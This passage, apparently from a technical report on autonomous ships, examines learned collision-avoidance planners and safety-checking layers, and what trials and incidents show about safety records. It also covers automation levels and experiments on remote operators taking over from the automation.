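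The researchers trained ten copies of each agent and tested them on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from the optimiser's searches. The table gives averages, with ranges covering three versions of the optimiser.

| Training | Obeyed the rule, random scenarios | Obeyed the rule, difficult scenarios | Reached the goal, random scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 36% | 75% |
| With search for violations | 89–90% | 72–73% | 44–47% |

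The compliance figures cover only scenarios in which a give-way rule applied. If every scenario counts, the ordinary agent scores 96% on the random set, because no such rule applied in 79% of them. A supplier could truthfully quote either number, so a buyer has to ask how many encounters required the ship to give way.

The difficult scenarios came from the same pool that the improved agents had trained on, which gives those agents an advantage similar to data leakage, so their 72–73% may be too high. The gain on random scenarios is more trustworthy, because there the ordinary agent had the advantage of training on the same kind of scenario. But the improved agents reached the goal much less often, perhaps because their larger detours used up the 20 minutes allowed.

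The ordinary agent's 36% is the most worrying result because the other ship obeyed the rules throughout. The test includes no ships that turn the wrong way or fail to give way, and such ships could make the results worse.

### Crowded water around Singapore

Pham and colleagues used a much harder setting. They trained models on traffic from January to September 2024 and tested them on traffic from October to December. In the anchorages, each episode begins with a real cargo ship or tanker entering the area. The model steers it every ten seconds to its anchoring place or exit, while the other ships repeat their recorded movements. A collision means two hulls overlap.

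The table compares three approaches in four groups of anchorages. The first is a model that imitates recorded navigators. The second adds reinforcement learning from the recorded voyages. The third combines the first model with a hand-written program that checks its proposed moves.

| Anchorage group | Test episodes | Collisions, imitation | Collisions, with reinforcement learning | Collisions, with checking program |
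|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 7,600 | 20% | 20% | 1.1% |
| AESPA | 7,068 | 45% | 45% | 3.4% |
| AEPBC | 4,219 | 28% | 27% | 1.9% |
| AWW | 2,454 | 25% | 24% | 2.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of ships that reached their destinations by 3 to 8 percentage points but hardly changed the collision rate. One likely reason is that the recorded voyages contained no collisions for the model to learn from. There must be other reasons too, because a method that practised in the simulator, and had collisions there, was no safer.

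Small errors matter more for a model that steers than for one that only predicts. A steering model that turns slightly late reaches a position that no recorded navigator was in, and its next decision is likely to be worse. One route predictor stayed closer to the recorded tracks than any of the steering models in all four groups, but when the simulated ship followed its forecast, the ship reached only 47–60% of the destinations. Low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a model can navigate.

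These collision rates come from research models in a simulator, so they do not predict accidents with a commercial product. The recorded ships cannot react, whereas a real officer would sometimes have moved out of the way. This cannot explain most of the collisions in the AEW anchorages, where most of the vessels were at anchor. The position reports are also about three minutes apart, and the researchers filled the gaps with straight lines, so some recorded turns are only approximate.

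Pham and colleagues also let copies of the same model steer every qualifying ship at once in the traffic lanes and at the crossings. The unrestricted PPO agent's collision rate rose from 5–28% of episodes, depending on the area, to 56–68%. The rate for the agent penalised for straying from human behaviour rose only from 3–11% to 7–14%. The unrestricted agent had evidently relied on other ships behaving as if experienced navigators were steering them. One autonomous ship's safety record among crewed ships may therefore be weak evidence of how safe its software would be in a port where many ships use it.

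### From the simulator to the sea

Simulators also leave out forces and errors that a real ship meets. A current of one knot carries a ship about 300 metres sideways in ten minutes. Pham and colleagues trained the imitation model without currents, then added realistic currents to the test. In the AEW anchorages, the share of ships reaching their destinations fell from 89% to 65%, and collisions rose from 20% to 32% of episodes. In the AESPA anchorages, the share reaching their destinations fell from 93% to 61%. The effect was much smaller in the eastern traffic lanes, where ships pass through quickly.

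Training with currents recovered up to 12 percentage points of the lost arrivals in the anchorages, depending on how the simulator modelled the ship's motion. The source of the data on currents changed in September 2024, and the data lacked tides for most of the training period but included them for the test period. This difference may explain part of the remaining loss.

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a simulator and then ran it on real water. The agent chooses one of 18 headings at each step, and the simulator calculates the forces from the hull, propeller and rudder. In every training run, the researchers changed the direction and strength of the current and added small errors to the observations and commands. The agent also receives its recent history to help it work out how the vessel is drifting, which a single observation cannot show.

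A mask removes headings that would soon lead to a collision. It uses the same kind of collision cone as the planner of Patil and colleagues. The researchers compared the agent with three alternatives on two simulated maps, each with three fixed and three moving obstacles. The table shows how often each method reached the goal without a collision.

| Planner | Coastline | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with mask | 93% | 90% |
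| Agent rewarded for obeying the COLREGs | 83% | 77% |
| Agent rewarded for following the collision cones | 77% | 47% |
| Hand-written collision-cone planner | 70% | 67% |

The ranking is uncertain because each agent was tested in few runs. Three copies of each agent made ten runs on each map, so a 90% success rate means 27 successes in 30 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 74% to 97%, which overlaps with the COLREGs agent's interval of 59% to 88%. A run also counted as a success only on the basis that the vessel arrived without a collision, and neither the winning agent's reward nor its mask depends on which vessel should give way.

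Cui and colleagues then installed the agent, without further training, on a 17-ton uncrewed vessel travelling at 10 knots. The coastline and fixed obstacles were simulated, but the system also accounted for real ships detected by AIS. A safety operator stayed in the cabin. The full agent completed both layouts smoothly and without collisions. An agent trained without the varied currents swung repeatedly from side to side, and one without memory steered erratically and collided.

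The trial shows that an agent trained entirely in simulation can steer a real vessel at sea. Cui and colleagues present recorded tracks but no success rate, so the trial does not establish how often this works. A 17-ton boat with two water jets also responds far faster than a loaded tanker, so the method would still be immature for the tanker even after a long record on the boat.

### Planners written by hand

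The main alternative is a hand-written planner, such as the collision-cone method of Patil and colleagues. It has no reward to exploit, but it still relies on assumptions. For example, a collision cone is exact only if both vessels hold course and speed, but a large ship takes time to reach a new velocity. Patil and colleagues therefore limit how much the commanded velocity can change in one step.

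This method also has trouble in crowded water. If the surrounding vessels leave no permitted velocity, the program commands a stop, which may be reasonable in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel with other ships close behind. Patil and colleagues tested the planner on standard simulated encounters with several vessels.

Planners that also calculate several steps ahead handle a ship's slow response better. However, according to Patil and colleagues, the amount of calculation can grow considerably with more traffic and a longer look ahead.

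In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the hand-written planner did worse than their agent. They attribute this to the planner ignoring the vessel's dynamics and the delay before commands take effect. The planner was a basic version, so the result doesn't show how a more careful one would perform. Results were closer in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), whose hand-written model collided in 3–4% of 2,000 simulated scenarios and complied with the traffic rules in 92–96%, depending on the type of ship. Earlier learned agents, tested on 400 of the same scenarios, reached the goal less often but collided in about 3%, so the hand-written model was not clearly safer.

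### Checking what the learned planner proposes

A third design lets a learned planner propose manoeuvres and has a hand-written layer reject the dangerous ones. Krasowski and Althoff built the strictest version. At each decision the layer works as follows:

1. It classifies the encounter and determines which ship must give way. If the other ship must, the agent may only hold its course and speed.
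2. If the agent's ship must give way, the layer simulates a set of manoeuvres that begin with a turn of at least 20 degrees. It assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed.
3. It keeps the manoeuvres in which the two hulls, with a safety margin, never overlap and which leave no risk of collision for the next seven minutes.
4. The agent chooses among those that remain. In an emergency, the layer takes the choice away and applies a fixed emergency action.

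Krasowski and Althoff prove that an agent restricted in this way always obeys their formal version of the rules. This is an advantage over testing, which can never cover every encounter. But the proof applies only to encounters between two ships, and only if the formal rules, the model of the ship's motion and the information about the other vessel are all correct.

The checking program in the Singapore experiments can handle many ships but does not prove that a plan is safe. It assumes that each nearby ship will keep its present speed and direction for the next 160 seconds. If the learned model's plan would then lead to overlapping hulls, the program substitutes a slower or different course. This prevented more than nine in ten collisions, as the table of anchorages shows. The program was almost as effective when there were currents it did not model, and when its information about other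 ships was up to 30 seconds old.

When the researchers added random errors of about 10 metres to the neighbours' positions, the program kept only 6% of its reduction in collisions. With 25-metre errors, the ship collided more often than it did without the program.

The program estimates a neighbour's speed from two positions ten seconds apart. If each position has an independent error of 10 metres, the difference between them has a typical error of √2 × 10, or about 14 metres, so the estimated speed is typically wrong by about 1.4 metres per second. Over 160 seconds, this makes the predicted position wrong by about 226 metres. In a crowded anchorage, the program can therefore predict that a neighbour will be on the wrong side of the ship.

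AIS positions can be off by about 10 metres. Consecutive errors are often similar, though, and partly cancel when the program subtracts one position from the other, so the real effect may be smaller. The program could also use the speed that AIS reports, or a tracker that averages over many measurements. Either change seems straightforward but would need its own tests.

A checking layer may also rely on manoeuvres that the ship cannot perform. Pham and colleagues got their lowest collision rates, 0.3% to 0.9%, when they set no limits on how sharply the ship could turn or change speed. With limits, the rates on the same episodes were 1.2% to 3.3%.

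The layer does not check for every danger. It cannot react to a boat that the perception system has missed, and it does not anticipate that a ship now on a safe course will turn towards its own ship. The Singapore program checks only whether hulls would overlap, so it can approve a turn that avoids a collision but breaks the COLREGs and confuses the other ship's officer. In Cui and colleagues' sea trial, the agent without a memory collided despite the active mask, because the mask assumed that the vessel would move in straight lines.

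In the AEW anchorages, the ship collided in about one episode in five under the learned model alone, so its safety there depended mainly on the checking program. An assessor of such a design should examine that program most closely. The program needs tests with realistic sensor errors, the ship's true turning and stopping ability, and other vessels that change course after the check.

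## How much sea experience is needed to show that a ship is safe?

A planner and its checking program can pass every simulated test and still meet something at sea that nobody simulated, so owners and authorities also want a record of safe voyages. If conventional ships have one collision per 200 ship-years, a new fleet needs about 600 ship-years without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it collides no more often. Most trials of autonomous ships have lasted hours, days or months.

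### What has gone wrong so far

Uncrewed craft have broken down, and they have collided with each other and with crewed boats. No one has publicly shown that a learned component was at fault in any of the following cases, though some causes remain undisclosed.

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship's Atlantic crossing tested its equipment's endurance, but one crossing provides hardly any evidence about how well a ship avoids collisions in traffic. The marine research organisation ProMare ran the 15-metre research trimaran in partnership with IBM, and AI controlled its navigation. On its first attempt, in June 2021, the ship turned back after three days with mechanical trouble. It left England again on 27 April 2022. About a month later, a fault in the circuit that charged the generator's starter batteries forced it to divert to Halifax, Canada, and it was towed the last 186 nautical miles. After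 repairs, it reached Plymouth, Massachusetts, on 30 June.

Software played a larger part in two US Navy accidents in 2025. Reuters reported that August that one drone boat had stalled during a July test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side and flew over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat approached at high speed and rode up after hitting a wave. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water and was rescued.

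An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That points to a problem in the connection between programs, not necessarily to a model that misread an image. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment. Reuters did not report whether the moving boat's perception system had detected the stalled one. An investigator would need to know this to tell a perception failure from a control failure.

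On 10 August 2024, a 4.8-metre research craft belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, collided with a 45-foot motor yacht on Lake Erie and became entangled in one of the yacht's propeller units. One person had a minor injury. Two days later, NOAA (2024) reported that the Coast Guard was asking about the craft's lighting and collision-avoidance system.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the Lake Erie collision in October 2026. Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the uncrewed vessel was holding its position automatically, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not assess or avoid nearby traffic, and its remote pilot monitored it only passively. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, and the radar and AIS equipment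 usual on local pleasure boats was unlikely to detect it. The causes were therefore the vessel's design and human supervision, rather than the failure of a learned collision-avoidance component, which the vessel did not have.

On 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* was heading for a wind turbine off eastern England with six people on board when it collided with *X18*, a 4.58-metre uncrewed survey craft. *X18* sank, and nobody was hurt. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has finished investigating, including the weather, the regulations, and visibility and communication between the two vessels, according to its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026). It is still preparing its full report, so the causes are not yet public.

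*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, probably describes the same accident, although it names neither vessel. According to CHIRP, the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low uncrewed craft. CHIRP considers this the main cause and questions whether the crew were also watching radar and AIS properly. But CHIRP does not explain why the uncrewed craft or its operators failed to avoid the collision, so software may have contributed.

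*X18*'s wreck is still on the seabed, and any data stored only on board is probably lost. Investigators need a learned detector's images and scores from the minutes before an accident to tell whether the detector contributed to it. Small uncrewed craft should therefore send at least part of this record ashore as they sail.

### What trials and services have logged

The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* has carried fertiliser from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik since spring 2022. By spring 2024 its owner, Yara, had counted 175 voyages of about 11 nautical miles and roughly an hour each. Together they covered about 1,900 nautical miles, less than one Atlantic crossing.

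Not all of the *Yara Birkeland*'s sailing has been autonomous. Offshore Energy's *Yara Birkeland, world's 1st fully electric autonomous containership* reports that the ship marked its third year of service in 2025. Yara dates the first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, to March 2023 in a text reposted by Climateer Invest (2024). Three people were still on board in April 2024 because of regulatory issues, and Yara planned to reduce the crew to two. Kongsberg, Yara's technology partner, says the ship handles most operations itself while people monitor it from shore. The safety record therefore reflects both the ship and its crew. To separate their contributions, assessors would need to know how often the crew stepped in.

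Smaller vessels already sail without a crew. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that the Norwegian company Reach Subsea had its first two uncrewed vessels working in the North Sea and Australian waters in May 2026. The company first had to convince the authorities that it had at least as much control as on a crewed vessel. However, Krogness describes the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* as remotely operated, so its record is mainly evidence about control from shore.

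Trials of larger ships have been short. In early 2022 the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay for MEGURI2040, a programme of Japan's Nippon Foundation. Later that year, Avikus' software steered the Korean gas carrier *Prism Courage* for about half of a 20,000-kilometre voyage from Texas to South Korea. Both ships had crews on board.

In October 2026, HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril demonstrated a 368-ton support vessel near Long Beach, California. According to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, control stations on shore monitored the test, which lasted about 3.5 hours and included changes of mission and responses to system failures. Such a test can show that a function works, but it is far too short to measure how often that function fails.

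The US Coast Guard gathered more sailing time on the Great Lakes. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) describes six ten-metre Saildrones, uncrewed craft powered by wind and solar energy, which worked there between April and early November 2026. Together they logged at most about 3.7 ship-years. The Coast Guard plans more tests in spring 2027.

### How little a clean record proves

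Suppose collisions happen at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* per ship-year. The probability of having none in *T* ship-years is e^(−*λT*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

If conventional ships have 0.005 collisions per ship-year, *T* must be 3/0.005 = 600 ship-years. Ten ships would need 60 years. The table applies the same formula to the trials, assuming that each had no collisions.

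| Experience | Time | Highest collision rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai and Anduril demonstration | 3.5 hours | One per 1.2 hours |
| *Suzaku*, round trip | About 40 hours | One per 13 hours |
| *Yara Birkeland*, to spring 2024 | About 175 hours | One per 58 hours |
| *Prism Courage*, automated half | About 16 days | One per 5 days |
| Six Saildrones, one season | At most 3.7 years | One per 1.2 years |
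| Fleet matching the conventional rate | 600 years | One per 200 years |

People expect the vessel near Long Beach to collide less often than once every 70 minutes because of its design and earlier tests. Its 3.5 hours without a collision add almost no further reason to expect this.

The rate of 0.005 is only an illustration, and the answer changes in proportion to it. A real comparison needs the rate for similar ships in similar waters. Accident counts alone don't give that rate. SAFETY4SEA's *UK MAIB annual data 2025* lists 880 occurrences involving merchant vessels, but these include much more than collisions, and calculating a rate also requires the number of ship-years in which they happened.

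Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as conventional ships has only a 5% chance of sailing 600 ship-years without a collision, and a fleet five times as safe has a 55% chance. If the authority allows one collision, the fleet must sail about 950 ship-years, but the safer fleet's chance of passing rises to 75%.

Showing that a ship is safe takes more sea experience in conditions where accidents are rarer. The Maritime Executive describes the planned unattended bridge on Polaris Shipping's ore carrier as a system for open-ocean passages with little traffic. If conventional ships collide only a tenth as often there, showing that the new system matches them would take 6,000 ship-years of open-ocean sailing. Even that record would be poor evidence that the system is safe in a harbour.

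The formula treats every ship-year as independent, which is optimistic for ships that run the same software. If a fleet of ten ships uses a detector that cannot recognise wooden boats, all ten have the same fault. It is more likely to show up if the ships sail different routes, and might never show up if they all stay on one quiet route, however long they sail.

### Getting evidence sooner

Assessors can learn faster by measuring events that happen more often than collisions, but they then have to assume something about how those events lead to collisions.

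One approach is to divide a collision into steps. In an invented example, a ship meets 200 boats a year on a collision course and fails to detect one in 1,000 of them in time. In one in 40 of those cases, the other boat also fails to avoid the ship. The ship then has

200 × 0.001 × 0.025 = 0.005

collisions a year from this cause. Showing that the detector misses no more than one boat in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 15 ship-years instead of 600. The one-in-40 figure has to come from other data, and it must hold in the particular cases where the detector fails. If most misses occur in heavy rain, which also makes the ship hard to see from the boat, the other boat might fail to avoid it half the time. The collision rate would then be 0.1 a year, or 20 times as high.

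Another option is to count near misses. In the British figures from SAFETY4SEA, merchant vessels had 596 marine incidents (broadly, dangerous events that stop short of an accident) and 35 serious or very serious accidents, or about 17 incidents for each such accident. If conventional ships had 100 close passes for every collision, their rate of 0.005 collisions per ship-year would imply 0.5 close passes per ship-year. A new fleet could then show that it matches that rate with six ship-years free of close passes.

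Estimating collision risk from near misses assumes that automated ships have the same ratio of close passes to collisions as crewed ships, and they may not. Officers who notice a boat late often still turn away in time. A ship that never detects the boat won't turn to avoid it, so more of its dangerous encounters end in collisions. It also won't record a close pass with a boat it did not detect. Near-miss counts therefore need an independent source, such as a shore radar or a second set of cameras whose recordings people review.

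On a ship with a crew, assessors can count interventions, the times when the crew takes over from the automation. Some interventions might have prevented collisions, while others came when the ship was about to turn anyway. Developers can replay each case in a simulator with the automation left in control, but they have to guess how the other vessel would have reacted. A falling count may mean that the software has improved, or that the crew has started to trust it too much. Comparing two systems by their interventions is fair only if their ships sail similar routes and their crews follow the same rules for taking over.

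A shipowner can also run the system on a crewed ship without connecting it to the rudder or engines. The system receives live sensor data and records what it would do. This adds almost no collision risk, and many ships can do it at once. If 600 crewed ships ran the system for a year, they would supply 600 ship-years of data on its perception.

Suppose the officers and the system both detect 900 boats, the officers alone detect another 50, and the system alone detects another 30. The system has then detected 900 of the officers' 950 boats, or 95%. If each misses boats independently of the other, both missed about 50 × 30/900, or two boats. But if fog hid another 20 boats from both, the counts and the estimate would stay the same, while the true number would be about 22. Boats that both miss are also among the most dangerous, so even this comparison needs some encounters with boats whose positions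 the testers know.

Silent running provides weaker evidence about manoeuvres. If the system proposes holding course and the officer turns, nobody learns what would have happened if the ship had held course. The planner also never has to recover from its own small errors, whereas the models in the Singapore simulator did. A disagreement does not always count against the software, because officers make mistakes too.

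Simulation can fill part of this gap by letting the planner carry out its own decisions, and it can cover thousands of ship-years quickly. It needs realistic physics and sensors, and a mix of encounters that matches the one at sea. Suppose a ship collides in one in 100 encounters with severe glare and one in 100,000 other encounters. If severe glare affects 1% of real encounters but only 0.1% of simulated ones, the simulated collision rate will be less than a fifth of the real one. Recordings from silent running can help correct the mix, because they show how often crewed ships meet such conditions.

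The value of this evidence depends on what owners record. Avikus expects experience from real-world testing to inform the mandatory version of the MASS Code, due in 2030. For that, owners would need to report the hours under automatic control, the traffic and weather, and every intervention and close pass, because a count of completed voyages would be of little use. They would also need to report the software version in use, since an update can weaken the evidence from earlier voyages.

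## How does the level of automation change the risk?

An automated ship's safety record depends on both software and people, and standards bodies have drawn up scales to describe how they divide the work. The table shows the ISO/IEC 22989 scale as ISO/IEC adapted it for the functional-safety report. The ship examples are illustrative.

| Level | Division of work | Example on a ship |
|---|---|---|
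| No automation | The operator has full control | An officer steers and keeps a lookout |
| Assistance | The system assists the operator | Software marks boats on a screen |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run automatically while a person stays in control | An autopilot holds the heading, and the officer decides when to turn |
| Conditional automation | The system keeps up a specific task, with someone ready to take over | Software avoids traffic while a remote operator stands by |
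| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside help | The ship crosses open sea alone, and a crew boards to take it into port |
| Full automation | The system performs its whole mission without outside help | A ferry sails from berth to berth with nobody stepping in |
| Autonomy | The system can change its goals or operating domain without outside control | A ship decides to serve a different port |

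On this scale, most "autonomous ships" are only automated, because people choose their destinations and set their limits.

According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, IMO adopted its earlier scale of four degrees in June 2021. Degree one is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Degree two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, and degree three is a remotely controlled ship without them. Degree four is a fully autonomous ship, although people ashore would usually still monitor it.

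The IMO's degrees of autonomy depend largely on where the people are and do not specify how closely they must pay attention. The operator of a degree-three ship might be steering it with a joystick or checking a map every ten minutes. An assessor needs to know which, because the two operators would react very differently to a sudden alarm.

### One ship at several levels

A ship can change its level of automation several times in one voyage. An officer might steer a cargo ship out of harbour by hand, let the software avoid traffic offshore, and hand over to a remote operator for a busy strait. Different functions can also be at different levels at the same time. The software might set the engine speed without help while only advising the officer on how to avoid collisions.

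*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes three modes of control from shore. In strategic control, an operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. In tactical control, the operator influences the decisions of one ship's automation, for example by telling it to pass behind a ferry. In direct control, the operator works the ship's functions, such as its rudder. An operator who switches to direct control of one ship has much less attention left for the rest of the fleet.

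Assessors learn little from a single automation level for the whole ship. It is more useful to list the automation level of each function on each leg of the voyage, and the events that change it.

### Why risk can rise before it falls

Partial and conditional automation leave a person responsible for the ship but give that person little to do. An officer who steers by hand has to keep watching the traffic, while one who supervises reliable software can stop paying attention for an hour without consequence and may then have only seconds to understand a dangerous encounter.

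Improving the software can even increase the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer steering by hand mishandles 8 of every 1,000 encounters. The owner then installs software that mishandles 50, but the supervising officer corrects 40 of these errors, leaving 10. An update cuts the software's errors to 20. Because errors are now rarer, the officer pays less attention and corrects only 8 of them, leaving 12. Software that mishandled only 5 encounters would be safer than any of these arrangements, even without supervision.

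Supervisors can also introduce errors. In an example from ISO/IEC, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes control of an automated car because it seems too slow.

Automation can also reduce officers' practice. Experienced officers who supervise today's systems learned to judge traffic by doing it, but their successors may not. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked mariners about an assistant for avoiding collisions. One respondent gave as a disadvantage that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". This is an opinion, not a measurement, but the concern is reasonable because the software would leave people mainly the encounters that are hardest for it to handle.

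### A handover, step by step

When the automation detects a problem and passes control to a person, researchers call it a handover. When the person has to detect the problem, they call it a takeover. In a handover to a remote operator, something can go wrong at every step:

1. **The system notices its limit.** The software may wait for several more camera frames before concluding that it cannot identify an object. If it waits too long, the alert comes late.
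2. **It alerts the operator.** Someone who has had little to do for hours may be thinking about something else. Someone who has had ten false alarms that day may finish another task first.
3. **The operator builds a picture.** The operator has to find the right ship on the screens, then work out where the other vessels are and where they are going. As Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, points out, remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on technology. They cannot feel the ship roll or step outside to look around.
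4. **The operator decides.** Over-trust is a danger here. If the radar shows an echo and the camera software shows open water, an operator who is used to the software being right may dismiss the echo.
5. **The operator takes control and acts.** If the ship has not registered the change of control, the operator may move the joystick while the automation continues to steer. Two people in the control room may each think the other has taken over. The communication link also delays both the video and the command.

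The same link delay matters more in close quarters than in open water. If video takes one second to reach shore and the command takes another second to return, two vessels closing at 22 knots get about 23 metres closer in that time. If the link fails, nobody ashore can take over.

In an early simulator trial with six participants, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* found that these problems could remain even in a system whose components the researchers assumed to be reliable.

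### Experiments with remote supervisors

The most informative experiments come from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people to supervise simulated vessels. Each participant dealt with a handover and then a takeover. The researchers varied whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer, how long the participant had been monitoring, the number of vessels, the time available, and whether a decision support system was working.

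Participants did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had 20 seconds instead of 60, and when they had no decision support. Navigators did no better or worse than gamers. Monitoring for 30 minutes instead of five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. A working shift lasts hours, so this is weak evidence that performance would hold up over a full shift.

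*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for a collision scenario. Its data come from a larger experiment in the same laboratory, apparently the one described above, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

The participants supervised a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry, which travelled at 3 knots, gradually stopped to let it pass, but this put the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The automation could not handle two boats at once, so the operator had to take control. The second boat started about 51 metres from the point of collision when the operator had 20 seconds to respond, and about 154 metres away when the operator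 had 60 seconds.

The table shows how often the operator took control before a collision.

| Task | Warning from the system | 20 seconds available | 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, light traffic | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | No | 0% | 100% |

Everyone took control in time when they had 60 seconds to do so. When they had 20 seconds, a warning made a large difference, and nobody who supervised three ferries without a warning took control in time.

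The percentages are imprecise. They are all multiples of 25%, so some may rest on only four trials. Even if all four operators in a group were too late, the true success rate could be as high as 49%, by the Wilson formula used earlier for kayaks. The broad pattern is more reliable, because available time, task complexity and warnings each had a statistically significant effect on takeover time. However, the harder task had both more ferries and more traffic, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

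Taking control in time did not ensure a safe distance. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate if both boats were still further away than the combined length of the ferry and the boat, or about 15 metres. Their model put the chance of an adequate takeover at 69% when the operator had 60 seconds and 20% when the operator had 20 seconds. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took control, and three more did afterwards. An assessor who measures only how quickly people press the takeover button would miss those last three collisions.

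Gamers again did about as well as navigators. This does not show that gamers could take over a tanker in a shipping lane, because steering a small ferry with a joystick in a canal is a poor test of seamanship, and a group of 32 is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

### How much time does a handover need?

Whether a handover works depends on how far away the system detects the problem. Suppose a small cargo ship travelling at 12 knots meets a vessel coming the other way at 10 knots. They close at 22 knots, or 11.3 metres per second. If the ship must begin its turn when they are at least 500 metres apart, detection at distance *D* leaves

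*t* = (*D* − 500) / 11.3

seconds. Detection at 1,500 metres leaves 88 seconds, and detection at 800 metres leaves 27.

The next table gives an illustrative budget for a remote operator who is already sitting at the controls.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The software confirms the object and recognises that it needs help | 10 seconds |
| The alarm sounds, and the operator turns to the right screen | 7 seconds |
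| The operator builds a picture of the traffic | 30 seconds |
| The operator decides what to do | 10 seconds |
| The operator takes control, and the command reaches the rudder | 5 seconds |
| Total | 62 seconds |

Detection at 1,500 metres leaves 26 seconds to spare. If the system detected the other vessel at 800 metres, the turn would begin when the vessels were about 100 metres apart. The system therefore has to detect the other vessel at 1,200 metres or more. An average detection range of 1,200 metres would not be enough, because the system would detect many vessels at shorter distances.

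Measurements on real operators could change these figures considerably. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites first results from highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that operators need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. That would use up most of the 27 seconds, and the software needs time as well.

A person who is resting elsewhere on the ship needs much longer. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 ship captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. This resembles conditional automation, with the junior officer in the role of the software. The captains said that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Nine said five minutes, and the longest answer was ten.

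At a closing speed of 22 knots, the vessels would come almost 2,000 metres closer in 2.9 minutes and about 6,800 metres closer in ten. An officer can therefore leave the bridge only if the system reliably detects problems several miles away. Radar can do this for large ships, but a small boat at that range is only a few pixels long in a camera image.

The captains usually had enough time to respond. In the most stressful call they remembered, they had an average of 8.1 minutes before it was too late to avoid the danger, and needed 3.1 minutes to respond. In their most recent emergency, they had 10.3 minutes and needed 3.2. More experienced captains did not report shorter response times. The captains gave these figures from memory, and those who had responded too late might be less likely to take part in such a survey. The averages also don't show the most important cases, in which a captain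 is called late and responds slowly.

### Supervising several ships

Owners hope to save money by having each operator supervise several ships, but there is little evidence that this is safe. *Foundation models on the bridge* notes that most remote centres still assign one operator to one ship. Its researchers knew of no published demonstration that one operator could supervise several ships acceptably in realistic conditions.

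A simple calculation shows why good results in calm conditions can mislead. Suppose one operator supervises six ships. Each asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes six minutes. The other five ships then keep the operator busy for

5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05

of the time, so when the sixth ship calls, there is a 5% chance that the operator is already occupied. If fog covers the whole area and each ship calls once an hour, the chance rises to 50%. The 62-second budget had 26 seconds to spare, so even a short wait could make the response too late.

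A second crew can take some of the calls, as in the Norwegian design that Krogness describes. This helps most if the second crew supervises ships in a different area, because if its own ships are in the same fog, it will be busy at the same time. Operators can also reduce the load in advance by slowing some ships down or keeping them in port when the forecast is bad.

An operator who leaves one ship to help another has to work out the first ship's situation again on returning. The first ship may have changed course in the meantime. Trials of multi-ship supervision should therefore include two ships calling for help at once, and measure how well the operator handles both.

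### Handing over when the model is uncertain

Murray and colleagues doubt that an operator can stay alert enough during long periods of automatic operation to notice when to step in, so they want models to signal the operator when their output is uncertain. Approval could then depend on whether the system can detect its limits and the operator can take control, rather than on high accuracy in every situation.

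The idea can reduce both workload and errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model left alone mishandles 25 of every 1,000 encounters. It is uncertain in 100 encounters, which include 20 of the 25 it would mishandle. The operator now deals with 100 encounters instead of supervising all 1,000. If the operator fails in a share *q* of them, the total number of errors is

5 + 100*q*.

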